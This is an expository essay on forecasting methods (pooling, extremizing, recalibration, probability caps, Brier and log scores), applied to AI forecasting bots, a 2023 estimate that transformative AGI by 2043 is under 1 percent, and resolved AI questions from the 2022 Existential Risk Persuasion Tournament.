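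Overconfidence among forecasters is another reason to extremize less. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) simulated two forecasters in settings where the right answer was known. When the two had separate evidence and reported it accurately, the best rule was to add their log-odds, which is the same as multiplying the mean log-odds by 2. When both exaggerated their log-odds by a factor of k, the best rule was to divide that sum by k, which is the same as multiplying the mean by 2/k.

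Suppose two experts with separate evidence both say 99 percent, and both exaggerate their log-odds twofold. Each has evidence worth odds of about 10 to 1, so together they have 99 to 1, and the plain log-odds pool of 99 percent is exactly right. If they exaggerate fourfold, roughly as much as the officials in Friedman's survey did, the extremizing factor is one half and the pool should fall to 91 percent. If the experts exaggerate by different amounts, the organiser should divide each expert's log-odds by that expert's own exaggeration factor k, which requires a track record for each.

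No single extremizing factor was exact when the forecasters shared some of their evidence. Suppose two experts both see one piece of evidence that favours the event 4 to 1, and each also has a private piece worth 3 to 1. If the private pieces both favour the event, both experts say 12 to 1 and the right answer is 36 to 1, which takes a factor of 1.44. If the private pieces conflict, the experts say 12 to 1 and 4 to 3, and the pool is right at 4 to 1 without extremizing, which is a factor of 1. In Tammet and colleagues' simulation of this case, the best common factor was 1.2, which still left an average loss of 0.044 bits a question, or 0.030 in the log score used here. That is more than the 0.020 that Sevilla gained on Metaculus by extremizing, so an organiser may gain more by asking experts what their evidence is than by tuning the factor.

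### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024 Metaculus has also run tournaments for bots, programs that search the news, ask a language model for a forecast and submit it without human help. It compares a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters it picks for their records. On yes-or-no questions, the bots' score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the probability their team gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave it. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18 percent lower than the professionals did.

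The gap between professional forecasters and bots has almost closed. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −1.25 over 99 questions in the spring of 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a score of −0.26, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On ForecastBench, a separate test, an AI model reached parity with superforecasters in July 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means the two are statistically indistinguishable. De Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

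Pooling helps bots as it helps people. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 86 percent of the prize-winning bots combined several forecasts for each question. But adding weak forecasters to a pool reduces accuracy. In the summer of 2026, the median forecast of the ten best bots did as well as the professionals, while the median forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.

Many bots run on the same few language models and read the same news, so they share much of their evidence. Some builders add a model from a different company mainly because its errors are less like the others'. The Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard of catastrophic risks uses the median forecast of four models from different families, without extremizing it. The models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 percent, with a median of 6 percent.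 If four models all forecast 99 percent, their agreement is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among four people who investigated separately.

### Recalibration

Bot builders have a common way to correct a forecaster who is regularly too timid, too bold or too inclined to say "yes". Logistic recalibration, also called Platt scaling, uses two numbers:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + c

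The organiser finds the a and c that would have given the best log score on a set of resolved questions. The extremizing factor a pulls forecasts towards 50 percent if it is below 1, and c shifts every forecast in the same direction. Extremizing away from a base rate is the special case where a = d and c = (1 − d)b, because b + d(M − b) equals dM + (1 − d)b. With the Metaculus base rate of 36 percent and a factor of 1.73, c is +0.42.

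The shift matters for AI because forecasters can be wrong in a consistent direction, as researchers may have been when they expected a Millennium-level proof so late. Suppose that milestones to which a panel gives a 10 percent chance happen 25 percent of the time. Extremizing away from 50 percent by a factor of 1.73 would turn 10 percent into 2.2 percent and make the error worse. A shift of +1.10 in log-odds turns 10 percent into 25 percent and 90 percent into 96 percent. The panel's confident "yes" forecasts need a smaller correction in probability than its confident "no" forecasts, though the correction in log-odds is the same.

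In a 2026 review of its work on bots, Metaculus reported that recalibration improved the bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 in the first half of 2025. That is about three times the improvement from extremizing the human crowd's forecasts by 1.55. On multiple-choice questions, the gain from recalibration was 0.005.

Recalibrating only one of two forecasters can also make it look better than the other. One AI system had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 Metaculus questions, worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. After recalibration it scored 0.0934, and its builders announced that it had beaten the crowd, whose forecasts they had not recalibrated. Critics also found that the result didn't hold on other questions, and suspected that the system's news search had turned up articles from after the forecast dates.

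### What a cap saves and what it costs

A cap limits how confident a forecast can be. With caps at 1 and 99 percent, a forecast of 99.9 becomes 99, 0.2 becomes 1, and forecasts between the caps stay the same. In the autumn of 2025, 38 percent of the prize-winning bots used some kind of cap, including 47 percent of the top 15 and 29 percent of the bottom half of the winners. Of the features that Metaculus asked the bots' builders about, capping had the strongest correlation with a winner's score, at 0.48.

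A survey like this compares many features, so some will look useful by chance. Metaculus surveyed builders again after the spring 2026 tournament and found no significant link between any feature and performance after correcting for the 33 tests it had run. The stronger argument for a cap is that bots sometimes mistake an open question for one that has already resolved, or read a number in the wrong units, and then submit a forecast near certainty. Suppose a bot misreads 2 percent of questions and is right half the time on those. When it forecasts 99.9 percent, the true probability is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or 98.9 percent, so a cap at 99 percent is almost exactly the right correction.

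Under the log score, capping a 99.9 percent forecast at 99 percent raises the penalty from 0.001 to 0.010 if the forecast comes true and lowers it from 6.91 to 4.61 if it fails. The reduction from one failure offsets the increases from about 254 successes, so the cap improves the average score if forecasts of 99.9 percent are wrong more often than one time in 255.

| How often forecasts of 99.9% come true | Average log score without a cap | Average log score with a cap at 99% |
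|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 99% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| 97% | 0.208 | 0.148 |

Capping a 99.9 percent forecast at 99 percent nearly doubles the expected log loss if 99.9 percent is right, but adds only 0.007 a question. If such forecasts come true 97 percent of the time, the cap reduces the expected loss by 0.060. The cap helps unless the forecaster is wrong less than once in 255 such forecasts, and very few human forecasters have shown that they are that accurate. The tournament volunteers who said 100 percent were wrong about one time in six. Under the Brier score, a cap at 99 percent hardly matters, since it adds at most 0.0001 to the score of a forecast that comes true.

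Capping each forecast before pooling also limits how far a single careless answer can move the log-odds pool. If three forecasters say 97 percent and a fourth says 99.99, the pool is 99.3 percent. Capping the fourth at 99 percent lowers the pool to 97.7 percent, which more than triples the implied chance of failure. The cap also makes it possible to pool answers of exactly 100 percent, which have infinite log-odds.

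For decisions about rare disasters, a cap can be far more costly than its effect on the log score suggests. Suppose a $5,000 precaution prevents a $1 million loss, so it is worth buying when the chance of the loss is above 0.5 percent. If the true chance is 0.1 percent, the precaution avoids an expected loss of only $1,000, but a cap that raises the forecast to 1 percent leads to buying it anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's AI models forecast a 0.01 percent chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47 percent chance by 2030. A cap would raise both forecasts to 1 percent, multiplying the first by 100 and roughly doubling the second.

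## A forecast under 1 percent for transformative AGI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) lists the steps needed for AI that can take over most human work, and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4 percent, or odds of about 249 to 1 against. This method can produce a forecast below 1 percent even when the forecasters aren't nearly certain about any single step. At the time, Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI. They wrote the paper for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation.

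### The milestone and its ten steps

The contest defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI" and set human cost at $25 an hour. A superhuman system that cost too much to run would not count, and neither would one that could do office work but not plumbing. They thought AGI under a looser definition was much more likely by 2043.

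| Step, assuming the earlier ones succeed | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| They invent a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
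| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the steps are related, because the chance that two things both happen is the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first. Each number in the table must therefore be the chance of that step given that the earlier steps succeeded, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say theirs are. Without that condition, they would have put the growth of chips and power well below 46 percent.

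The forecast depends heavily on the deadline. Sanders guessed about 3 percent by 2053, nearly eight times the 0.4 percent forecast for 2043, and he and Allyn-Feuer gave the same milestone a 41 percent chance by 2100.

### Small changes in every step

Ten steps at 60 percent each multiply to 0.6 percent, while ten steps at 75 percent multiply to 5.6 percent, about nine times as much. Yet a 15-point difference on one step is hard to defend, since even superforecasters in the intelligence tournament could usefully distinguish only about 11 levels of probability.

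The paper's own numbers are just as sensitive. Doubling the odds at every step raises 60 percent to 75, 16 to 28 and 95 to 97, and the product from 0.4 to 3.3 percent. For the product to reach 10 percent, ten equally likely steps would each need a probability of 79 percent. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and they invite readers to substitute their own probabilities.

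Sanders had placed 15th among about 10,000 people in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament whose questions mostly resolved within months or a few years. He thought his record showed that he could tell a 3 percent chance from a 30 percent chance fairly well. Telling 0.4 percent from 3 percent is harder. Among 250 forecasts of 0.4 percent, about one event should happen if the forecaster is right, and seven or eight if the true chance is 3 percent, but nobody has made and resolved 250 forecasts like this one.

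### Extremizing other people's forecasts

Many readers had seen much higher forecasts elsewhere. The paper argues that a reader who sees many independent estimates near 20 percent should move to about 10 or 7 percent, which is extremizing. Moving from 20 to 10 percent multiplies the log-odds by about 1.6 (from −1.39 to −2.20), and moving to 7 percent multiplies them by about 1.9 (to −2.59). Both factors are within the range that worked in the intelligence tournament, and the smaller is close to the 1.55 that worked best on Metaculus.

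Published AI forecasts are not independent, because forecasters share much of their evidence and read one another's work. But with many forecasters, a little independence is enough to justify factors this small. Suppose n forecasters all start at 50 percent, all arrive at the same estimate, and each get a share f of their log-odds from evidence that nobody else has. The right factor is then 1 + (n − 1)f. With ten forecasters, a factor of 1.6 requires an f of only about 7 percent, and 1.9 requires 10 percent.

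The starting point is a bigger problem, as it was with the safety audit. Few people would start at 50 percent for machines doing nearly all human work within 20 years. If the forecasters started at 5 percent, extremizing by a factor of 1.6 moves the pooled forecast from 20 percent up to 39 percent, whereas a 50 percent start would move it down to 10 percent. Published forecasts seldom give a starting point, so a reader can't know which way to adjust the pooled forecast, and it is safer to leave it at 20 percent.

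Extremizing doesn't justify moving from 20 percent to 0.4 percent, because that would take a factor of 4.0, slightly more than the largest that Satopää and colleagues found in the tournament data. A reader who gave the paper's 0.4 percent the same weight as one forecast of 20 percent would get 10.2 percent by averaging the probabilities and 3.1 percent by averaging the log-odds.

### Steps that succeed or fail together

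Several commenters on the paper objected that progress on one step usually means progress on the others. Better algorithms make AI cheaper to run, and cheaper AI attracts money for chips. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders agreed that the steps are closely related but answered that conditional probabilities already account for this, which leaves the dispute over whether their numbers are in fact conditional.

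Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI progress is easy, in which case each of five technical steps has a 90 percent chance of success. Otherwise each has a 30 percent chance. Any one step, taken alone, has a 48 percent chance, and multiplying the five chances together gives 2.5 percent. But the chance that all five succeed is 17.9 percent, seven times higher, because the steps tend to succeed together when progress is easy. A forecaster who conditions each step on the success of the earlier ones would give 48, 64, 78, 85 and 88 percent. The numbers rise because each success is evidence that progress is easy.

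The paper assigns its five technical steps probabilities of 60, 40, 16, 60 and 46 percent. The steps aren't equally hard, so the lack of a steady rise doesn't prove a mistake. But the fourth and fifth probabilities are conditional on AI that can already learn any job faster than a person and do it for under $25 an hour. In that world, a 46 percent chance of building enough chips and power seems low.

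Sanders defended the forecast by arguing that if cheap AGI arrives by 2043 at all, it will probably arrive near the end of that period, and that an AGI can't help to build the factories needed to train it. A commenter replied that such a world would have very capable AI by 2030 or 2035, well before AGI. Sanders agreed, but expected only a modest speed-up from it. If AI did half the work at a company like OpenAI, which he put at 400 people, those people could do the work of 800, but they would then be waiting for chips. He said the main source of his disagreement with his chief critic was how fast AI improves itself.

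The same difficulty affects the later steps. One commenter pointed out that much of the war risk came from Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips today, while the fifth step assumes production has already grown massively, probably in many places. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the estimate may have stuck too closely to where chip factories are today.

### Routes around a step

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps also gives too low a forecast if some of the steps aren't necessary. The paper's chief critic compared its method to estimating a 1 in 32 chance that the sum of five random quantities will be above its average, on the assumption that each quantity must be above its own average. The right answer is 1 in 2, since a high value in one makes up for a low value in another. Algorithms and computing power trade off in the same way, because a better algorithm needs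 fewer chips.

Sanders replied that the paper averages over a wide range of computing requirements instead of assuming a fixed one. This addresses part of the objection, but the paper still treats learning as a separate step, which some commenters thought unnecessary. An AI that learned a job as slowly as a person could still be copied a million times once it had learned. Sanders gave the examples of a swimming instructor and a chief executive, whose skills come from years of contact with people rather than from data a company can buy.

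Other commenters wanted to drop steps because they cared about a different milestone. Superhuman AI could be dangerous even without robots or low running costs, and removing those two steps raises the product to 4 percent. Removing the growth of chips and power as well raises it to 9 percent. These are forecasts of that other milestone, which is also worth forecasting.

The list has five events that could slow AI down and none that could speed it up. A commenter added an international race, an expensive AGI that makes scientific breakthroughs, and an investment boom, and gave each a 5 percent chance of putting a world that was off track back on track. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent, which raises the final forecast from 0.4 to about 14 percent. If each has only a 1 percent chance, the forecast is still 3.3 percent.

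The commenter conceded that 5 percent may be too high, because it is harder to speed up a world decades behind schedule than to delay one barely on schedule. But the answer now depends very little on the original ten steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they had given these scenarios no probability of their own, and that doing so was very reasonable and would lead to much higher numbers. This was the most damaging point in the discussion, because even a small chance of a route missing from their list would make a forecast of 0.4 percent too low.

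### Shading every step down

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, coined the name "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, giving each a cautious probability and trusting the small product of those probabilities. People are reluctant to write 97 percent for a step they can imagine failing. If a forecaster sets each of ten probabilities at four-fifths of its correct value, the product is about nine times too low. Random errors would partly cancel, but caution lowers every estimate.

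The depression step may be an example. The paper assumes about a 10 percent chance of a depression over the period and a 5 percent chance of one that derails AI, which implies that half of all depressions would derail it. A commenter found no sign that past financial crises had slowed growth in the size of AI models, their training data or the strength of chess programs, and suggested one in ten instead. That would raise the step's probability from 95 to 99 percent, a small change by itself, but the same bias in the other steps would have a large combined effect.

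Multiplying steps sometimes works. Another commenter noted that businesses routinely estimate how many website visitors will buy something by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and that this works better than guessing the total. But those businesses can measure thousands of visitors at each stage, whereas Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had to guess every number.

One reader asked for a margin of error around the 0.4 percent. Sanders replied that the event will either happen or not, so the probability already expresses the uncertainty. That is correct, but the probability then has to include the chance that the list of steps is wrong. Suppose someone else thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the list is wrong, and would put transformative AGI by 2043 at 20 percent in that case. Their forecast becomes 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 20, or 2.4 percent. To stay below 1 percent, they have to be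 about 97 percent sure that the list is right.

### The steps in December 2026

Three and a half of the 20 years have passed, and some of the steps look different now. The last column of the table illustrates how a reader might revise the numbers, but its values are not measurements.

| Step | State in December 2026 | 2023 forecast | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | AI has solved mathematics problems that researchers expected it to reach in about 2054 | 60% | 90% |
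| Faster learning | True for much writing and coding, unproven for jobs people learn by physical practice | 40% | 70% |
| Under $25 an hour | True for much computer work, not for every job | 16% | 50% |
| Robots | No robot on sale can do most manual jobs | 60% | 60% |
| Chips and power | Spending has grown several-fold since 2023 | 46% | 70% |
| Regulation and AI-caused delay | Still open | 63% | 63% |
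| War, pandemic and depression | None has stopped AI development | 60% | 65% |

The last row changes little because most of the period is still ahead. If the risk is the same every year, a 60 percent chance of getting through 20 years becomes a 65 percent chance of getting through the remaining 16.5.

The cost step had the lowest forecast, and the evidence against that forecast is the clearest. The paper estimated that a human brain does 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and its guesses for AGI ranged widely around that figure. The chief critic tested the method on driving. If driving uses a tenth of the brain, it should take at least 10¹⁹ operations a second, but the computers in self-driving cars used about 10¹⁴. Sanders called this an excellent argument but was reluctant to revise much, because the cars still handled unusual situations and unfamiliar places far worse than people did.

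Language models have since made the gap harder to explain. A rack of 72 of the Nvidia chips that companies began installing around 2025 does roughly 10¹⁸ operations a second at the low precision used to run models, about a hundredth to a thousandth of the paper's estimate for one brain. Yet one rack serves many users at once, and models running on such hardware write software and prove theorems. Physical work may need more computing power, so the step isn't settled.

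Self-driving cars have developed much as Sanders expected. Driverless taxis have spread city by city, and nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere. Sanders wrote in 2023 that the forecast would not change if driverless taxis were widely used across the United States by 2030 but rare elsewhere, and few people owned self-driving cars. Rapid expansion into every country, however, would be a strong reason to raise it. The forecast's chief critic expected in 2017 that people could hail driverless taxis in 10 to 20 American cities by mid-2023, but the actual number was zero or one.

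The revised numbers multiply to about 5.4 percent, nearly 14 times the original forecast. A reader can use such a revision to test a near-certain forecast long before the outcome is known. If a calibrated forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts of 0.4 percent, about four of the events will happen. If the forecaster later raises some of these forecasts to 5.4 percent and stays calibrated, about 5.4 percent of the events in that group will happen. Only about four events happen in all, so the group can contain at most about 74 forecasts. A calibrated forecast of 0.4 percent therefore has at most about a 7 percent chance of ever reaching 5.4 percent.

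That counts against the original number but doesn't refute it. A reader who trusts the robots and chips steps less could arrive at 2 percent, and a calibrated forecast of 0.4 percent may rise that high up to a fifth of the time. Even after the revision, a forecaster would be about 95 percent sure that AI will not be doing nearly all human work by 2043 at the price the paper requires. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may well be right about the outcome, but a single "no" would give almost no evidence about whether 99.6 percent was a better forecast than 95.

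## The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament and the Mathematical Olympiad

Nobody can score a forecast for 2043 yet, but some near-certain forecasts about AI have already resolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the world's best school mathematicians. Superforecasters gave AI almost no chance of doing so by 2025, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

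### Four months of forecasts and arguments

The tournament's 169 participants, superforecasters and experts on particular risks, worked on 172 questions from June to October 2022, first alone and then in teams. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the institute rewarded accurate forecasts, gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate, and used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take decades to resolve. Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for predicting what another group of forecasters will say.

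The organisers hoped that the experts and the superforecasters would persuade each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the plan as combining the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. But *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had moved the other much after four months of discussion. During the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' forecasts for the arrival date of "advanced AI" shrank by 38 percent, while the spread among the AI experts grew by 35 percent. An organiser should therefore extremize the superforecasters' final forecasts less than their first ones, because by the end they had heard the same arguments.

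By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. They covered renewable energy, carbon capture, biological and nuclear weapons, and AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the outcomes.

### From a year to a probability

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written just before the 2025 contest, noted that no AI had yet scored high enough for gold. The contest took place on July 15 and 16. OpenAI announced a gold-level result on July 19, and Google announced one within days.

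Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and domain experts had given it 8.6 percent. Neither group stated these probabilities directly, because the question asked when AI would win gold. On the tournament's question about advanced AI, forecasters gave the years by which they thought it had a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of arriving. Getting a probability for a particular deadline from such answers requires fitting a curve, and the choice of curve affects the result, as it did in the AI Impacts surveys.

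Suppose a forecaster in October 2022 gives AI a 5 percent chance of winning a gold medal within five years and a 50 percent chance within 13. A straight line from zero to the first point gives a 3 percent chance within three years, while a lognormal curve through both points gives 0.6 percent. If AI wins within those three years, the log score is 3.5 with the line and 5.2 with the curve. The Brier score is 0.94 with the line and 0.99 with the curve, so the choice between them has little effect on it. The superforecasters' figure of 2.3 percent suggests that most of them would have put the 5 percent point later than 2025, which would make their log score similarly sensitive to that choice.

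The 2025 deadline is also a problem because it was chosen from the outcome. Someone who had been 95 percent sure of a gold medal by 2023 would have been wrong about the date, yet would get an almost perfect score on whether it happened by 2025. A fairer method is to score every year as a separate yes-or-no question and add up the penalties, so that this person loses points for 2023 and 2024. With squared errors, this is called the continuous ranked probability score. The 2025 deadline didn't give either group in the tournament an undeservedly good score, since both expected the medal too late.

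| Forecast | Chance of gold by 2025 | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | 0.955 | 3.77 |
| Domain experts | 8.6% | 0.835 | 2.45 |
| Answering 50 percent | 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The experts did better than the superforecasters on both scores, but both groups did far worse than someone who knew nothing and answered 50 percent. The gap between the groups' log scores, 1.32, is the natural logarithm of 8.6/2.3. The experts gave the medal 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had trusted both groups equally should now trust the experts 3.7 times as much on this kind of question. This is modest evidence, slightly more than a forecaster needs to move from 50 to 78 percent.

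Two well-known writers on AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had already set the 2025 deadline. In early 2022 they disagreed about whether AI would win gold at an Olympiad by then. Christiano gave it about 8 percent, and *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives Yudkowsky's forecast as 16 percent. The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two because he gave it twice the probability. His log score was 1.83 and Christiano's was 2.53, where lower is better. Yudkowsky thought progress could be very sudden, but even he would have scored better by answering 50 percent.

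Extremizing would have made the tournament's forecast much worse, because the forecasters had all erred in the same direction. Pooling the log-odds of the two groups gives 4.5 percent. Multiplying the pooled log-odds by 1.55, the factor that worked best on Metaculus, lowers this to 0.9 percent, and multiplying by 2.43, the factor from the intelligence tournament's first year, lowers it to 0.06 percent. The log score worsens from 3.1 to 4.7 and then 7.4.

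### Three language-model benchmarks

The tournament also asked forecasters to predict the best score AI would reach by 2024 on several tests of language models. MATH contains contest mathematics problems, MMLU contains multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level, and QuALITY contains questions about long texts. AI scored higher than both groups expected on all three. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the result, which for a test score is best read as the chance of scoring at least that high.

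| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The MATH forecasts show how quickly a confident forecast about AI can go out of date. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, examined them in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In the first stage, the superforecasters were 95 percent sure that the best score on the MATH benchmark in 2024 would be below 55 percent. In July 2022, around the time they answered, Google's Minerva model raised the record from 7 percent to 50 percent. The superforecasters then raised their forecasts, and the experts may have looked better at first only because they had heard about Minerva before answering.

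In August 2023, Steinhardt also tested the final forecasts a year early. He used the Metaculus crowd, which had seen another year of progress, to estimate the probability that AI would score higher than each group's 95th percentile forecast, which should be 5 percent. The estimates were 25 percent on MATH and 50 percent on MMLU for the superforecasters, and 15 and 30 percent for the experts.

| Forecaster | Level they were 95 percent sure AI would not exceed on MATH | Metaculus crowd's chance that AI would exceed it |
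|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 95% | 15% |
| Steinhardt | 97.5% | 7% |

Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH was 80.7 percent, almost identical to the experts' 80 percent. The only real difference was 2.5 points at the top of the range, which halved the chance of a miss. He attributes this to practice, since most novices make their 95 percent ranges too narrow. Judging by the superforecasters' 9.3 and 7.2 percent, both results seem to have landed just inside their limits.

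A participant on Hypermind, a forecasting site whose users did worst in Steinhardt's comparison, recalled that an earlier version of its form limited how wide a forecast could be. Anyone who wanted to leave a 5 percent chance of a very high score may have been unable to. Soon after Steinhardt's cutoff date, GPT-4 reached 84.3 percent on MATH by writing and running code, against a record of 69.6 percent without it, and readers argued about whether results with code should count. A forecaster who was 95 percent sure that AI would stay below 80 percent would have been wrong only if they counted.

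### Brier and log scores near certainty

The two scores agree about the Olympiad, but they can disagree about smaller errors. If the right probability is q and a forecaster reports p, the expected Brier score is worse than the best possible by (p − q)², and the expected log score is worse by

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)),

which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

| Right probability | Reported probability | Extra Brier score | Extra log score |
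|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.0081 | 0.016 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.00008 | 0.014 |

Under the Brier score, a nine-point error has the same expected penalty anywhere on the scale and in either direction. Under the log score, the expected penalty for saying 99 percent when 90 is right is about twice the penalty for saying 90 when 99 is right, and about nine times the penalty for saying 59 when 50 is right. Compared with a forecaster who gives the right probability, one who says 99 when 90 is right gains 0.095 on each of the 90 percent of questions where the event happens and loses 2.30 on each of the other 10 percent, for an average loss of 0.144. One who says 90 when 99 is right loses 0.095 on 99 percent of questions and gains 2.30 on the other 1 percent, for an average loss of 0.071.

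The scores can therefore rank the same forecasters differently. Suppose two people forecast the same ten events, nine of which happen. One gives every event a 99 percent chance and the other gives every event 80 percent.

| Forecast on all ten events | Average Brier score | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.470 |
| 80% | 0.100 | 0.362 |

The ideal forecast was 90 percent, so the first person was off by nine points and the second by ten. The first person does slightly better on the Brier score. The second does much better on the log score, because they allowed for 20 percent failures and the first person allowed for only 1 percent, when the actual rate was 10 percent.

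The argument for the log score is that it heavily penalizes a tenfold error in the chance of failure, the error that would mislead the support company. Log scores also add up as evidence does. The difference between two forecasters' total log scores on the same questions is the logarithm of how many times as likely the outcomes were on one forecaster's probabilities as on the other's. This holds if each forecast takes the earlier outcomes into account.

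The argument for the Brier score is that one forecast can't dominate it. Imagine that someone answers 38 questions and gives 0.1 percent to one event that happens. This adds 0.18 to the average log score, about half of what the Metaculus crowd's log-odds pool scored over 899 questions. It adds only 0.026 to the average Brier score, less than a quarter of the crowd's. If the 0.1 percent was a typing error, or came from an analyst's choice of curve, the log score mostly measures the error. It also forces the organiser to decide what to do about answers of zero. Replacing them with 1 percent makes each miss cost 4.6, while replacing them with 0.01 percent doubles that. Perhaps for such reasons, the institute uses the Brier score for its own test of AI forecasters, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?*

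The log score is the better main measure for a panel whose forecasts are mostly between 90 and 99 percent, because the Brier score barely reflects the differences the panel is meant to find. The organiser should announce in advance how zeros will be handled, ask for the probability directly instead of deriving it from dates, and let experts confirm extreme answers. The Brier score is a useful check, because a forecaster who does well on it but badly on the log score has made a few very confident misses, which the organiser can examine individually.

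### Accuracy on all 38 questions

Over all 38 questions, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, although the experts did much better on the AI questions. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the gap between the tournament's most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put the average member of the public at about the third percentile of the tournament.

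Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the largest gap between groups. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore focus more on recruiting enough forecasters than on choosing between superforecasters and specialists.

Individual forecasters nevertheless failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecasts did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, though the evidence for that is weak, and did not beat the trend algorithm. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple algorithms do well on both. They are much less reliable on a question like the Olympiad. As of 2022, no AI had won a medal, so an algorithm that gave no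 change a probability of 100 percent would have had a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log score.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in two climate technologies. For green hydrogen, made with renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median forecast of the 2024 cost was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts were further off in both cases, which helps to explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Adjusting every technology forecast towards faster progress to correct for the misses on AI would have made the climate forecasts worse.

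The institute also tested whether forecasters' short-term accuracy correlated with their views on long-term dangers, because a link might help the public judge whom to believe about extinction. The correlations were all close to zero.

### Four questions with one cause

The four AI results in the table look like strong evidence that the superforecasters were badly calibrated on AI. Over many questions, the probabilities a calibrated forecaster gives to results at least as good as the actual ones should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, with an average of 50. The superforecasters averaged 9.7 percent and the experts 24.6 percent. If the four questions were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7 percent or less about one time in 1,000, and 24.6 percent or less about one time in 25.

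But the questions were not independent. Better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks, and the models that won gold at the Olympiad came from the same line of research. If one common cause decided all four outcomes, they amount to a single test, and a calibrated forecaster would do as badly as the superforecasters about one time in ten and as badly as the experts one time in four. The actual dependence was somewhere between none and complete. The results are good evidence that both groups expected AI to progress too slowly in those years, but much weaker evidence about how far to trust their other near-certain forecasts.

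Other sets of AI questions gave different results. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy applied the same test to an earlier Metaculus tournament on AI and found that the outcomes were spread evenly, with no sign that the crowd's forecasts were too slow or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a different group's forecasts with five benchmark results for 2025.

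| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs in real software | 88% | 80.9% |
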